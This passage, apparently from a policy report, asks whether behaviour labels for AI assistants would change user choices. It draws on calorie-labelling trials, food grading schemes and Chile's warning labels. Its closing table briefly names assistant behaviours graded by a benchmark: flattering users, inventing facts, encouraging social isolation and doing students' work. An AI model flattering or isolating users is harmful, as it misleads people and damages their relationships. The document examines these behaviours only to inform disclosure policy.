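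Craswell objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider pay too little attention to the specific purpose of each disclosure law they judge. A label meant to push developers into retraining their models can succeed even if users ignore it. In *Disclosure* (2014), Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman reviewed the psychological research and found that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but a significant effect on those who must provide it. One explanation, which they call the telltale heart effect, is that providers overestimate how closely the public is watching and change their behaviour accordingly.

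The restaurant grades also seem to have worked largely through sellers. Dranove and Jin report that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, mainly because restaurants and home cooks became more careful rather than because diners switched to cleaner restaurants. This evidence answers much of the critique as it applies to supply, but the doubts about users' choices remain.

Loewenstein and colleagues add that disclosure can also make providers behave worse. The best-known example comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict of interest exaggerated more than those who did not. Disclosure gave them a strategic reason to exaggerate, since they expected listeners to discount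 the advice, and a moral excuse, since the listeners had been warned. Listeners did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing now looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source.

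These results are a reason to prefer a label from an independent body to a disclosure from the chatbot itself, such as "I may tend to agree with you". They are weaker evidence about how developers would behave if they were graded. Each adviser in the coin experiment faced one listener and had nothing to lose afterwards, while a developer with a bad grade for flattery must expect journalists to check it again next year. Still, a company could treat a published bad grade as permission to leave the problem alone, especially if the grade doesn't drive users away.

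### A chain model of the demand response

A label leads a user to leave an assistant only if the user notices the label, understands it, learns something new from it, has an acceptable alternative and then switches. The share of users who switch is the product of five shares, one for each step, each measured among the people who got through the previous step. The shares below are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works.

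| Step | Assumed share | Users left out of 1,000 | Final result if this share rises by 0.1 | Final result if this share is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the label | 0.5 | 500 | 2.16% | 3.6% |
| Understand it | 0.6 | 300 | 2.10% | 3.0% |
| Learn something new | 0.4 | 120 | 2.25% | 4.5% |
| Have an acceptable alternative | 0.5 | 60 | 2.16% | 3.6% |
| Switch | 0.3 | 18 | 2.40% | 6.0% |

No single assumption is especially pessimistic, yet only 1.8% of users switch. The same increase has the largest effect when applied to the lowest share. Adding 0.1 to the last step raises the result by a third, while adding 0.1 to understanding raises it by only a sixth. On these numbers, spending the whole design budget on a clearer label would target the step with the least to gain. Making it easy to move saved conversations to another assistant might achieve more.

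Different assumptions would change which step most limits the label's effect. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a survey in which fewer than 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. If only 1% of users noticed the AI label and the other shares stayed the same, fewer than four in 10,000 would switch, and publicity would matter far more than anything else.

Disclosure should change people's choices mainly when it differs from what they already believe. New York's heart-surgery ratings had little effect overall on which hospitals patients chose, but Dranove and Jin report that market shares did change at hospitals whose rank differed from people's prior beliefs. A label that confirms an assistant's reputation will therefore change few people's choices, however many read it. Labels should have more influence on people new to AI assistants, just as health-plan ratings had more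 influence on people choosing a plan for the first time.

An estimate of 1.8% is not absurdly low compared with other markets. When the US government published health plan ratings for its retired employees, the ratings led an estimated 0.7% of them to choose a different plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who changed, but only $1.11 averaged over all the retirees. Inertia is strong in health insurance, so the figure for assistants could well be higher.

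Losing a small share of customers can matter to a seller. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that a hospital scoring far below expectations stood to lose $1.4 million in revenue a year. An assistant with 100 million users would lose 1.8 million of them if 1.8% left, although the developer's net loss would also depend on how many users arrived from elsewhere.

Changing how they use an assistant takes people fewer steps than switching, because they don't need a better alternative. On the same assumptions, 120 of the 1,000 users learn something new. If 30% of them start checking the assistant's answers or stop asking it for praise, 36 people change how they use it, twice as many as switch. The difference is larger where every assistant scores badly, as they do on learning, because users have less reason to switch.

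Shares measured in separate surveys of the whole population can't just be multiplied together, because the steps are not independent. Suppose half of all users are keen on such information and half are indifferent. Of the keen users, 90% notice the label and 50% would switch if they reached the last step. Among indifferent users, both figures are 10%. The population averages are still 50% and 30%, but the share of all users who switch rises from 1.8% to about 2.8%, because the users who notice the label are also more likely to switch.

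The dependence can also work the other way, because keen users may already know their assistant's faults. If only 20% of them learn something new, compared with 60% of indifferent users, the average is still 40% but the result drops to about 1.4%. Changing the label can also shift several shares at once. An extra row may teach some readers something new and make others stop reading. Unlike separate tests of attention, comprehension and intention, a trial that follows the same people from first seeing the label to choosing an assistant captures these connections.

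## Calorie counts on menus: trials and national mandates

Calorie counts on menus are the closest large-scale precedent for a descriptive label, which gives a number without judging the product. Trials of these labels cover every step from noticing the label to choosing a meal, because researchers record what people order with and without the counts. England has required the counts since April 2022. Such laws are still spreading, as Al Amir reports in *Abu Dhabi mandates calorie labelling on restaurant menus from June 2027*.

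### What the trials found

*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health evidence. Eighteen were randomized trials, and 16 of the 25 studies took place in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets. Pooled results from 16 trials with 9,850 participants showed that calorie counts reduced the energy people selected by 1.8%. In a 600 kcal meal, that is 11 kcal, less than in a level teaspoon of sugar. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is 6 to 15 kcal, so the effect is small but very probably real.

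Some trials measured calories per meal and others per day, so Clarke and colleagues expressed every result as an effect size. The pooled *d* was 0.06, less than a third of what researchers conventionally call small. Clarke and colleagues then converted this to calories for a typical British meal of 600 kcal. Individual meals have a standard deviation of 185 kcal, so the effect is about 11 kcal (0.06 × 185).

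They rate this finding as high-certainty evidence because the trials agreed closely and the well-conducted ones had most of the weight in the analysis. The effect size *d* was 0.05 both in the restaurant trials and in the one supermarket trial, but 0.29 in laboratories that did not try to imitate a real restaurant or shop. Only two of the 16 trials took place in such laboratories, so chance could explain the difference. Still, it is a reason for caution about experiments in which participants see little besides the label.

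Labels seemed to have a larger effect on what people ate, a reduction of 5.9%, or 35 kcal in the same meal. The estimate comes from eight trials with 2,134 people, all in laboratories and lasting less than a day. Clarke and colleagues had concerns about the methods of all but one, and rated the evidence as low-certainty. The effect on eating could be larger than the effect on ordering because people can leave food on the plate, but the 1.8% estimate for ordering is much better supported.

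The estimate has shrunk as the evidence has improved. A 2018 Cochrane review estimated, from three trials, that labels reduced calories bought by 7.8%. About 95% of the weight in the new estimate comes from studies that the 2018 review did not include. Early experiments with labels on AI assistants could overstate the effect in the same way, particularly if they are small or take place in artificial settings.

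An effect of 11 kcal per meal could still matter for public health. Clarke and colleagues cite an official estimate that an extra 24 kcal a day would account for a gain of 9 kg over ten years, and about one in ten English adults gained more than that between 1999 and 2009. But the benefit depends on people seeing labels often and responding to them for years, and the longest of the randomized trials lasted 13 weeks.

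The review's literature search ended on 2 August 2021. Clarke and colleagues searched again in September 2023 but did not fully integrate the results, so their estimate includes no data from England's mandate.

### England's mandate

Since 6 April 2022, restaurants, cafés, pubs and takeaways in England that belong to businesses with at least 250 employees have had to show the calories in their dishes wherever customers choose their food. Menus must also state that adults need around 2,000 kcal a day.

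For *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*, Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,578 customers at 330 outlets in four parts of England. They interviewed about half between August and December 2021 and the rest in the same months of 2022. Customers listed what they had bought, shared and left uneaten, and the researchers looked up the calories in a database of restaurant menus.

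| | 2021, before the law | 2022, after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets showing calorie counts | 21% | 80% |
| Customers who noticed them | 16.5% | 31.8% |
| Customers who used them when ordering | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Average calories bought | 1,007 | 1,081 |
| Average calories eaten | 909 | 983 |
| Average underestimate of the meal | 247 kcal | 217 kcal |

The raw averages for calories bought and eaten rose, but the two groups of customers differed somewhat. After adjusting for the type of outlet, the time of the visit and the customers' characteristics, Polden and colleagues estimated that calories bought rose by 11 kcal (interval −27 to +50) and calories eaten by 19 kcal (interval −15 to +52). Neither change was statistically significant.

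Customers did become better at judging the calories in their meals. The raw improvement was only 30 kcal, but people tend to underestimate large meals more, and the meals in the second survey were larger. After adjusting for meal size and other differences, the improvement was 61 kcal.

The survey had no comparison group, and its first round took place soon after the government lifted Covid restrictions. Other changes between the two years could therefore have hidden an effect of the labels. Many outlets did not issue receipts, so the researchers often relied on customers' memories.

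*Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly purchases in England with those in Scotland and Wales, where the law does not apply, for 13 weeks before the law and 34 weeks after it. The data came from a panel of about 7,500 people in Great Britain who log the prepared food and soft drinks they buy away from home. Because some chains had put calorie counts on their menus across the whole UK, the researchers left large chains out of the Scottish and Welsh figures.

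Before the law, people in England bought an average of 2,349 kcal a week away from home. Afterwards, they bought 96 kcal less than expected from the comparison, but the interval runs from 471 kcal less to 280 kcal more.

The panel's calorie data were also rough. For 69% of products, the researchers had no calorie value and estimated one from similar products in similar outlets. If a customer switched to a lower-calorie dish of the same kind, the data might show no change. The data provider collected calorie values only once, mostly in the summer of 2022, so the study could not detect changes to the dishes themselves.

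### Do the results conflict?

Unlike the trials, the English studies did not find an effect, but they were too imprecise to detect one as small as 1.8%. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the width of each confidence interval.

| | Average before the law | A fall of 1.8% | Changes compatible with the data | Fall the study had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
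| Exit survey, per meal | 1,007 kcal | 18 kcal | −27 to +50 kcal | About 55 kcal (5%) |
| Purchase panel, per week | 2,349 kcal | 42 kcal | −471 to +280 kcal | About 540 kcal (23%) |

The exit survey's interval includes a fall of 11 kcal and one of 18 kcal, which is 1.8% of the larger meals these customers bought. A fall of 2.5%, the top of the Cochrane range, would be only 25 kcal. But the survey is evidence against the larger effect that once seemed likely. Its interval excludes a fall of 47 kcal, the figure that Polden and colleagues took from the 2018 review and planned the survey to detect.

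A fall of 42 kcal a week, or 1.8% of the 2,349 kcal people bought, is well within the panel study's interval. The expected effect is even smaller because the law covers only large businesses. People bought 922 kcal a week from large chains, and 1.8% of that is 17 kcal.

The results look less compatible if the *d* of 0.06 is converted to calories using the standard deviation between customers in the exit survey, about 630 kcal, instead of the 185 kcal for typical British meals. The expected fall is then 38 kcal, which the survey's interval excludes. But much of the variation between customers arose because the survey covered very different outlets. Pub customers, for example, bought about 839 kcal more than similar customers in cafés. The law also raised the share of outlets with labels by 59 percentage points rather than 100, which would reduce the expected fall to about 22 kcal. At most,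 this comparison suggests that the effect in England was at the lower end of what the trials found.

Both English teams draw somewhat stronger conclusions than their data allow. Polden and colleagues calculated that their results were 547 times as likely if calories had stayed the same as if they had fallen. But they used the raw averages, which rose by 74 kcal, so the calculation cannot show whether purchases would have risen slightly more without labels. Kalbus and colleagues conclude that calorie labelling alone is unlikely to change purchasing much across the population. That may well be true, but their interval includes a fall of 20%. They also describe the studies behind the Cochrane estimate as mostly laboratory work, but half of the 16 pooled trials took place in restaurants, workplace cafeterias or supermarkets, and field trials had most of the weight in the pooled estimate.

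Polden and colleagues would have needed about 25 times as many customers, or roughly 160,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 11 kcal. The same calculation applies to experiments with AI labels. A simple two-group trial needs about 390 people in each group to detect an effect size (*d*) of 0.2, but about 4,400 in each to detect 0.06. If a trial with a few hundred participants finds no effect, a behaviour label could still work as well as a calorie count.

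### From noticing to ordering

In England, awareness changed much more than behaviour. The share of outlets with labels nearly quadrupled, but the share of customers who noticed them only doubled. Of those who noticed labels after the law, 22% said they had used them. The law therefore seems to have led about four more customers in every 100 to use the labels. If each of them chose a dish with 200 kcal less, the average per customer would fall by only 8 kcal, so a small average reduction can reflect a substantial change by a few people.

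A larger survey had similar results. Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy in out-of-home food*, analysed four years of answers from 39,625 adults in England and in places without mandatory calorie labelling, including Mexico and most Canadian provinces.

| Adults in England who had recently visited a restaurant | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
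| Noticed nutrition information on their last visit | 19.7% | 25.8% |
| Said it influenced their order | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Had ordered something different because of it in the past six months | 15.2% | 17.7% |

The share of people who noticed calorie information rose by 4.8 percentage points more in England than in the other places, and the share who ordered something different rose by 2.8 points more. The increase in people who said the information had influenced their last order was not clearly larger in England. People did not eat out less often, so there is little evidence here that labels drive customers away. These results are self-reported, and people who ordered something different did not necessarily order fewer calories.

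Part of the problem was that many labels were hard to see or missing. Polden and colleagues cite an inspection in which only 15% of English outlets met every requirement of the law. In the US, 94% of chains in one study had put up calorie counts, and about 60% of customers noticed them. A law requiring an AI label would likewise need rules on where the label appears, and somebody to enforce those rules.

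In the framework that Essman and colleagues use, diners must not only notice calorie counts but also want a healthier meal and know how much energy they need. The knowledge condition is easier to meet for calorie counts than for the scores on a behaviour label. Menus in England print the daily 2,000 kcal reference next to the counts, and in US research, 64–73% of people could state their daily needs accurately. Users have no similar reference for judging a 74% pass rate on invented facts. The motivation condition is easier to meet for behaviour labels, because few people want an assistant that makes things up, whereas a lighter meal often means giving up a dish the customer wanted. Flattery may be more like food, because some users enjoy it.

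Awareness may also have effects that these studies did not measure. Someone who learns that lunch contained 1,000 kcal might eat a smaller dinner at home, which neither the exit survey nor the purchase panel would record. A trial of AI labels that records only which assistant people pick would likewise miss changes in how they use it.

### Who responds

In the exit survey, the odds of using the calorie counts were about two-thirds lower for customers without qualifications beyond school than for better-educated customers. This fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that disclosure mainly helps educated people. Men were also less likely than women to use the counts.

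It is less clear that education affects how much people's orders change. Polden and colleagues found no difference in the change in calories by education, age, sex or ethnicity, but their survey was too small to detect an overall effect of 11 kcal, so it could hardly have detected differences between groups. In the Cochrane review, the *d* was 0.08 in trials with better-off participants and 0.04 in trials that also included poorer people. That difference was borderline statistically significant, and none of the trials studied only disadvantaged people. Kalbus and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 12 trials that found no difference by age or socioeconomic status.

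### People with eating disorders

An average can also hide opposite reactions. *Impact of out-of-home nutrition labelling on people with eating disorders* (Trompeter, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 studies, including an experiment by Haynos and Roberto in which 716 women ordered from a virtual menu. When the menu showed calories, women with anorexia or bulimia ordered fewer calories, women with binge eating disorder ordered more, and the others ordered about the same. The groups were small (seven women had anorexia and 23 had bulimia), so the size of these effects is uncertain. In a trial that measured only average calories, a lower-calorie order from someone with anorexia would count as a success.

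Many people with eating disorders say that the labels harm them. *Does menu calorie labelling cause or exacerbate eating disorders?* (Brealey, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes a UK survey of 583 people with a diagnosis, of whom 55% thought calorie counts might worsen their symptoms, although 43% supported the policy. In the survey itself, *Acceptability and perceived harm of calorie labeling and other obesity policies*, a participant who alternated between restricting food and bingeing said that calorie counts made it easier to restrict, but that a high-calorie meal could then trigger a binge. Other participants found the numbers reassuring.

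Trompeter, Nadarajah and colleagues (2026), in *Views of people with disordered eating on current and alternative out-of-home calorie*, surveyed 1,001 people in England who had experienced symptoms of an eating disorder, with or without a diagnosis. England's policy had affected 62% of them negatively and 19% positively, by their own account. A statistical analysis of their views and behaviour divided them into five groups:

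| Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Highly negative, avoids outlets with calorie counts | 20% |
| Highly negative, does not avoid them | 11% |
| Moderately negative | 18% |
| Neutral | 24% |
| Positive | 26% |

People who currently binged were more likely to be in the positive group. But in the menu experiment, women with binge eating disorder ordered more when they saw calories. People may therefore welcome a label that does not help them, so approval ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behavior.

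There is much less evidence that calorie labels worsen eating disorders than that they cause distress. Brealey and colleagues found only one study that measured symptoms before and after labels appeared. It found no change in anxiety, body image or unhealthy weight control among 299 female students when a university cafeteria introduced calorie counts. But the labels were up for only a week, and the researchers did not select students for having a diagnosed eating disorder. The surveys could overstate distress, since people with strong views may be more likely to take part.

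Enough people are at risk to matter. *Examining use of restaurant nutrition information among adults living in England* cites two UK surveys in which 6.3% and 10.1% of respondents showed signs of disordered eating. By comparison, 6.4% of customers in the exit survey said they had used the labels after the law took effect.

English restaurants may offer a menu without calories on request, but Brealey and colleagues report that only 12% of 90 outlets had one. Asking for one can also be distressing, so they want such menus to be compulsory. Participants in Trompeter and colleagues' 2026 survey preferred optional calorie counts, such as counts behind a scannable code, to seven other policies. Optional counts would protect people who don't want to see the numbers, but a smaller share of other customers would probably notice them.

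Clarke and colleagues did not assess harms. *The Calorie Labelling (Out of Home Sector) (England) Regulations 2021* require the government to publish its first review of the rules by April 2027, and it could use that review to look for both benefits and harms. A label on emotional dependence would need a similar check before launch. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company might react to a D grade differently from a parent choosing a homework helper, and a trial that averaged results across both groups could miss the difference.

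## Traffic-light, graded and warning labels on food

A diner who sees a calorie count still has to decide whether 1,000 kcal is a lot. Labels with colours, grades or warnings provide that judgement, so they ought to work better for people in a hurry. Trials suggest that a single grade works somewhat better than numbers, though its effect in real supermarkets is small. Evidence from Chile suggests that a label's effect also depends heavily on whether shoppers learn something new from it.

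### What a shopper learns in a few seconds

The British traffic-light label lists the amounts of nutrients such as fat, sugar and salt in a portion and colours each one red, amber or green. A shopper watching their salt can check it quickly, but someone who wants the healthier of two pizzas may have to weigh a red for salt on one against a red for fat on the other.

Nutri-Score, which some manufacturers and retailers use in France, Germany, Belgium and Spain, gives each food a single grade from A to E so that shoppers don't have to weigh its nutrients themselves. The grade is based on a total that adds points for calories, sugar, saturated fat and sodium and subtracts points for fruit, vegetables, fibre and protein. The label shows the whole coloured scale with the product's own grade enlarged, so even people new to the label can tell that B is the second best of five.

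Each of Chile's black octagons carries one message, such as "High in sugar", and a product can have up to four. When the rules took effect in June 2016, the limits for solid food included 22.5 g of sugar and 350 kcal per 100 g. The signs are quick to read but coarse, since a cereal with 23 g of sugar gets the same sign as one with 45 g. Foods without added sugar, salt or saturated fat are exempt, so plain oats carry no warning even though they exceed the calorie limit.

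The AI Nutrition Label combines the first two formats. Its nine separate grades resemble a traffic light, and its overall grade resembles a Nutri-Score.

### Four labels in French supermarkets

In 2016, the French health authorities had to decide which of four competing labels to endorse. The first was Nutri-Score, and the second was Nutri-Couleurs, a French version of the traffic light. Food industry groups backed the third, Nutri-Repère, which gave the same figures as Nutri-Couleurs but with plain blue bars, so it was the closest of the four to numbers alone. The fourth, SENS, was developed for retailers and used coloured triangles to advise how often to eat a product.

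*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial run at the authorities' request. The researchers randomly chose ten supermarkets for each label and 20 more as a control group. Workers put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in four categories: fresh prepared foods, pastries, breads and canned meals. The labels stayed up for ten weeks. The researchers used loyalty-card records to compare purchases in the last six of those weeks with the same weeks of 2015, then compared the change in labelled stores with the change in control stores.

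They measured nutritional quality on a British scale from −15 (best) to 40 (worst). Nutri-Score is based on the same scale, which may have given it some advantage. The last column of the table comes from a laboratory experiment with the same labels.

| Label | Shoppers who noticed labels | Ranked three products correctly, before and during the trial | Purchases of the healthiest third of products | Change in basket score, supermarkets | Change in basket score, laboratory |
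|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | 48% | 56% → 89% | +14% | −0.14 | −2.65 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 31% | 61% → 28% | +8% | −0.12 | −1.40 |
| SENS | 46% | 65% → 79% | about +4% | −0.06 | −0.81 |
| Nutri-Repère | 37% | 61% → 21% | about +6% | −0.02 | −1.02 |

Only Nutri-Score clearly increased purchases of the healthiest products, by 14%. Shoppers bought few of these products to begin with, so the increase amounts to one extra healthy item per category for every 48 shoppers over six weeks. Purchases of the least healthy third did not clearly change. The average basket therefore improved by only 0.14 points, or 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 0.31 points to a worsening of 0.03.

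Nutri-Score seemed to work best where products differed most. The estimated improvement was 0.28 points for fresh prepared foods, the most varied category, and there was none for breads, the least varied. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just four categories and the estimate for each was uncertain. But it makes sense, because a grade helps little when most products on a shelf are about equally healthy.

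Better understanding did not reliably lead to better shopping. Interviewers asked shoppers to rank three products, using the nutrition table on the back of the pack before the trial and the new labels in labelled stores during it. SENS improved the rankings but hardly changed what people bought. Nutri-Couleurs made the rankings much worse, perhaps because its colours can conflict, yet it had the second-best results on purchases. A behaviour label that performs well in a comprehension test could likewise have no effect on which assistant people use.

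The trial is also a rare test of how shoppers respond to missing labels. Manufacturers could refuse the stickers, and Grossman's theory predicts that shoppers would assume the worst about products without one. Sales of unlabelled products did not clearly fall, whichever of the four labels was in use. The estimates are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that shoppers assumed the worst.

### Why the laboratory estimates were so much larger

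The laboratory figures come from Crosetto, Lacroix and colleagues (2019), in *Nutritional and economic impact of five alternative front-of-pack nutritional labels*. They asked 691 people to order two days' food for their household from a catalogue of 290 products. The participants then unexpectedly had to order again, either from a catalogue with labels or, in the control group, from the same unlabelled one. Everyone had to buy some of the food they had chosen, so the choices were not merely hypothetical.

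Even so, the laboratory effects were on average 17 times as large as those in the supermarkets. Chance cannot explain the gap for Nutri-Score, because the favourable end of the supermarket interval, an improvement of 0.31 points, is still less than an eighth of the laboratory figure.

The experiment made the labels hard to ignore. Participants had seen the same catalogue without labels shortly before, and the researchers explained the label to them. The label appeared on every product that could legally carry one, while many products in the supermarkets had none. Participants also knew that researchers were watching their choices. Crosetto and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory increased attention to the labels, and say they designed the experiment to compare formats, not to predict the size of the effect in shops.

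The laboratory experiment was better at ranking the labels than at predicting the size of their effects. Nutri-Score came first and Nutri-Couleurs second both in the laboratory and in supermarkets, though the other two labels swapped places. But the effects in supermarkets were much smaller, so the laboratory figures are a poor forecast. Dubois and colleagues cite a study that used the laboratory figures to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths a year in France, and they suggest repeating the calculation with the supermarket effects. Experiments with labels for AI assistants may likewise be better at finding the best format than at predicting how many people would switch.

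In the laboratory, participants reacted mainly to the best and worst grades and treated those in between much alike. If users of AI assistants do the same, an F on learning may influence them, but the difference between a B- and a C+ probably won't. That would be fortunate, since ImpactBench can't reliably distinguish models with such close grades.

Participants who saw Nutri-Score or the traffic light also largely stopped consulting the detailed nutrition tables. A clear grade on the front of a layered behaviour label would likewise make people less likely to open the explanation behind it, so the front layer must be accurate enough to use without that explanation.

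### Is one grade better than several signals?

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a compulsory front-of-pack label that would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugar separately as low, medium or high. The newest large comparison of formats is a US study, *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases* (Grummon, O’Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which compared a version of this label with other designs. The researchers randomly assigned 5,636 adults to one of six labelling systems and gave each a $35 budget in a simulated online supermarket with about 5,300 products.

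The reference group saw labels only on healthier products, as many US shoppers already do. Their baskets scored 58.5 out of 100 for healthfulness.

| Labelling system | Change in basket score compared with the reference group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high for each nutrient | −0.04 | −0.80 to 0.72 |
| "High in" warnings | +0.36 | −0.40 to 1.11 |
| One rating from poor to best, on every product | +2.42 | 1.66 to 3.17 |

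Combining the existing positive labels with either of the first two systems made no clear difference. The single rating beat every other system, and its effect did not vary detectably with income, education or the ability to understand nutrition information. This is more encouraging than Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that disclosure mainly helps educated people, although the researchers did not size the trial for such comparisons.

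The "High in" warnings did have a narrower effect. People who saw them chose about 0.4 fewer products that were high in at least one of the three nutrients, nearly the same reduction as with the single rating. People can respond to a warning about a specific problem without choosing a healthier basket overall.

These effects may be larger or smaller in real shops, because participants shopped once and paid nothing. The researchers had told them that one in 50 would receive the groceries, but those chosen got a gift card instead. The label designs also differed in several ways, so the trial cannot show whether the advantage came from the single scale, the wording or the presence of a label on every product.

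Real-world evidence is scarce. In a 2025 review of earlier reviews, the British innovation charity Nesta looked for the best estimate of how front-of-pack labels affect calorie intake. It found a 2021 review by Song and colleagues that compared label formats directly, but 95% of that review's studies took place in laboratories. The only trial of packaged food in real shops that met Nesta's criteria was the French trial. Nesta based its own estimate on the two French labels that displayed calories, which excluded Nutri-Score.

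The evidence favours labels that interpret the numbers over numbers alone, but it isn't conclusive. A pooled analysis of field studies by Cadario and Chandon, mostly in restaurants, found an effect size of 0.17 for labels that evaluate the food and 0.10 for labels that only describe it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the French trial, Nutri-Score increased purchases of the healthiest products significantly more than Nutri-Repère did, but adding traffic-light colours to the same numbers made no clear difference. In an earlier experiment by Crosetto, Muller and Ruffieux, however, people put together healthier diets with numeric labels than with traffic lights, provided they had enough time.

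A single grade suits food because nutritionists broadly agree on what makes a product healthier. Users of AI assistants want different things, so a label could let them pick the behaviour that matters most to them and show a single grade for it alongside the full scale.

### Traffic lights in a hospital cafeteria

A study at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston found a larger and more lasting effect, but the hospital also changed how it displayed some items. In March 2010, its main cafeteria began marking every item green, yellow or red, with permanent signs explaining the colours. Unlike the British system, it gave each item one colour. Three months later, the cafeteria moved the healthiest drinks, crisps and sandwiches to eye level and put baskets of bottled water near the food stations.

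Thorndike, Gelsomin and colleagues (2019), in *Calories Purchased by Hospital Employees*, followed 5,695 employees through their payroll-linked purchases. The average purchase contained 565 kcal before the programme, 19 kcal less after one year, and 35 kcal (6.2%) less after two. The two-year drop is about three times the Cochrane estimate for calorie counts alone. Calories from red items fell by 23%, while calories from green items rose by only 4%. These employees mainly cut back on the worst-rated food, whereas French shoppers bought more of the best-rated food.

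*Healthy Behaviors through Behavioral Design*, a review of such programmes, reports that sales of red items fell by 9.2% in the first three months, when the cafeteria used labels alone, and by a further 4.9% after it moved the products. This suggests that the labels accounted for much of the early change, but they may also have continued to have an effect after the move.

There was no comparison cafeteria, so a general trend towards healthier eating could explain part of the result. The most frequent customers also made nine fewer purchases a quarter by the second year, and the researchers could not tell whether they were eating less or buying food elsewhere. Mixed programmes like this one are common. *A Scoping Review of Choice Architecture to Promote Healthy Nutrition* covers 20 studies in hospital cafeterias. Thirteen combined several changes, and only two tested item labels alone.

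An app store could copy the whole programme by showing grades and listing better-graded assistants first. Researchers could not then tell from a change in downloads how well the grades would work without the new order.

### What Chilean shoppers did

Chile's labels were compulsory and nationwide. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, used records from Walmart, which accounts for more than 40% of the country's supermarket sales. They tracked what about 524,000 regular customers bought from May 2015 to March 2018, almost two years after the labels were introduced.

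| Per dollar spent | Before the labels | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 27.3 g | 24.9 g | −9% |
| Calories | 488 kcal | 457 kcal | −6% |

These figures reflect both shoppers choosing different products and manufacturers changing their recipes. They are also before-and-after comparisons with no control group, because the law took effect throughout Chile at once.

The law also banned selling labelled products in schools and advertising them to children under 14. Both bans could have reduced demand, especially for children's cereals, so the overall fall does not measure the effect of the octagons alone.

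Shoppers' reactions varied widely by type of food. After the law, sales of labelled products fell relative to unlabelled ones by 26% for cereals and about 10% for soft drinks, with no notable change for burgers or sweets. Because these changes are relative, the 26% gap could mean that labelled cereals fell by 13% and unlabelled cereals rose by 13%, if every lost sale of a labelled product became a sale of an unlabelled one.

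Barahona and colleagues attribute much of the difference between cereals and soft drinks to what people already knew. They asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, to estimate the contents of various products. The correlation between the average guess and the true figure, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.94 for sugar in soft drinks but only 0.23 for calories in cereal. Shoppers were therefore more likely to learn something new from a sign on a healthy-looking granola than from one on a bottle of cola.

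There are other possible explanations. Soft drinks are mostly either high in sugar or sugar-free, so a cola drinker who dislikes diet cola has no similar drink with less sugar to switch to. Sugar content varies more gradually among cereals. People may also accept more sugar in a soft drink than in a breakfast cereal.

A comparison among cereals resolves much of this doubt. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) divided labelled cereals into two groups by how many calories people thought they contained. Sales of cereals wrongly believed to be low in calories fell by around 40% relative to unlabelled cereals, and stayed down. Sales of cereals already thought to be high in calories also fell at first, but the drop faded within six months. Both groups carried the same kind of label and faced the same advertising ban, so neither the label's design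 nor the ban can easily explain the difference.

A study by Araya and colleagues, which both papers cite, provides further support. It used the period before the law took effect, when labelled packages had reached some stores but not others. The labels reduced demand for cereals but not for chocolate or cookies, which few people could have thought were healthy.

Labels can cause a large shift between products but bring only a small benefit. In the researchers' model of the cereal market, with recipes and prices held constant, the labels reduced sugar intake from cereal by 6.8% but calories by only 0.6%. Some shoppers moved to oatmeal, which has less sugar but, because of the exemption, can be high in calories without carrying a warning. A behaviour label could have the same weakness if users switched to an assistant that scored better on the label but was no better on something the label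 left out.

Labels caused almost no switching between types of food; people who wanted cereal looked for another cereal. About 62% of cereal products received a warning and eggs received none, yet cereal kept its 9.9% share of spending on breakfast foods.

This made the choice of limits very important. Chile set one limit per nutrient for all solids and another for all liquids. As a result, in categories that made up 59% of spending, virtually all products were labelled or virtually none were. In those categories, the labels could not help anyone choose a better product of the same kind.

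### Which assistant behaviours could surprise users?

The lesson from Chile for AI assistants is that a label is likely to change people's choices when it corrects a mistaken belief and when similar assistants differ on the behaviour it describes. People must also care about that behaviour. The table applies the first two conditions to ImpactBench's results. The second column is a judgement, because those results don't include what users believed beforehand.

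| Behaviour | Would the score surprise users? | Do assistants differ? | Likely effect on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming social relationships, for example by encouraging isolation | Probably, since it may look like friendliness in a short trial | Widely: pass rates range from 17% to 83% | Largest |
| Flattery | Probably, since users can mistake agreement for being right | B- for GPT-5.6 Luna, B for Claude Sonnet 5 | Small for this pair, larger where the gap is wider |
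| Invented facts | Partly: users may know that assistants make things up, but not which do so most | A- for both models | Small for this pair |
| Doing students' work for them | Probably for parents, less so for students | Most do badly: the average pass rate is 16% | Small |

Harm to social relationships is the best candidate, but another assistant isn't a close substitute for someone already attached to their own. A label warning of this harm would therefore probably influence parents and new users more than people who already rely on a chatbot for company.

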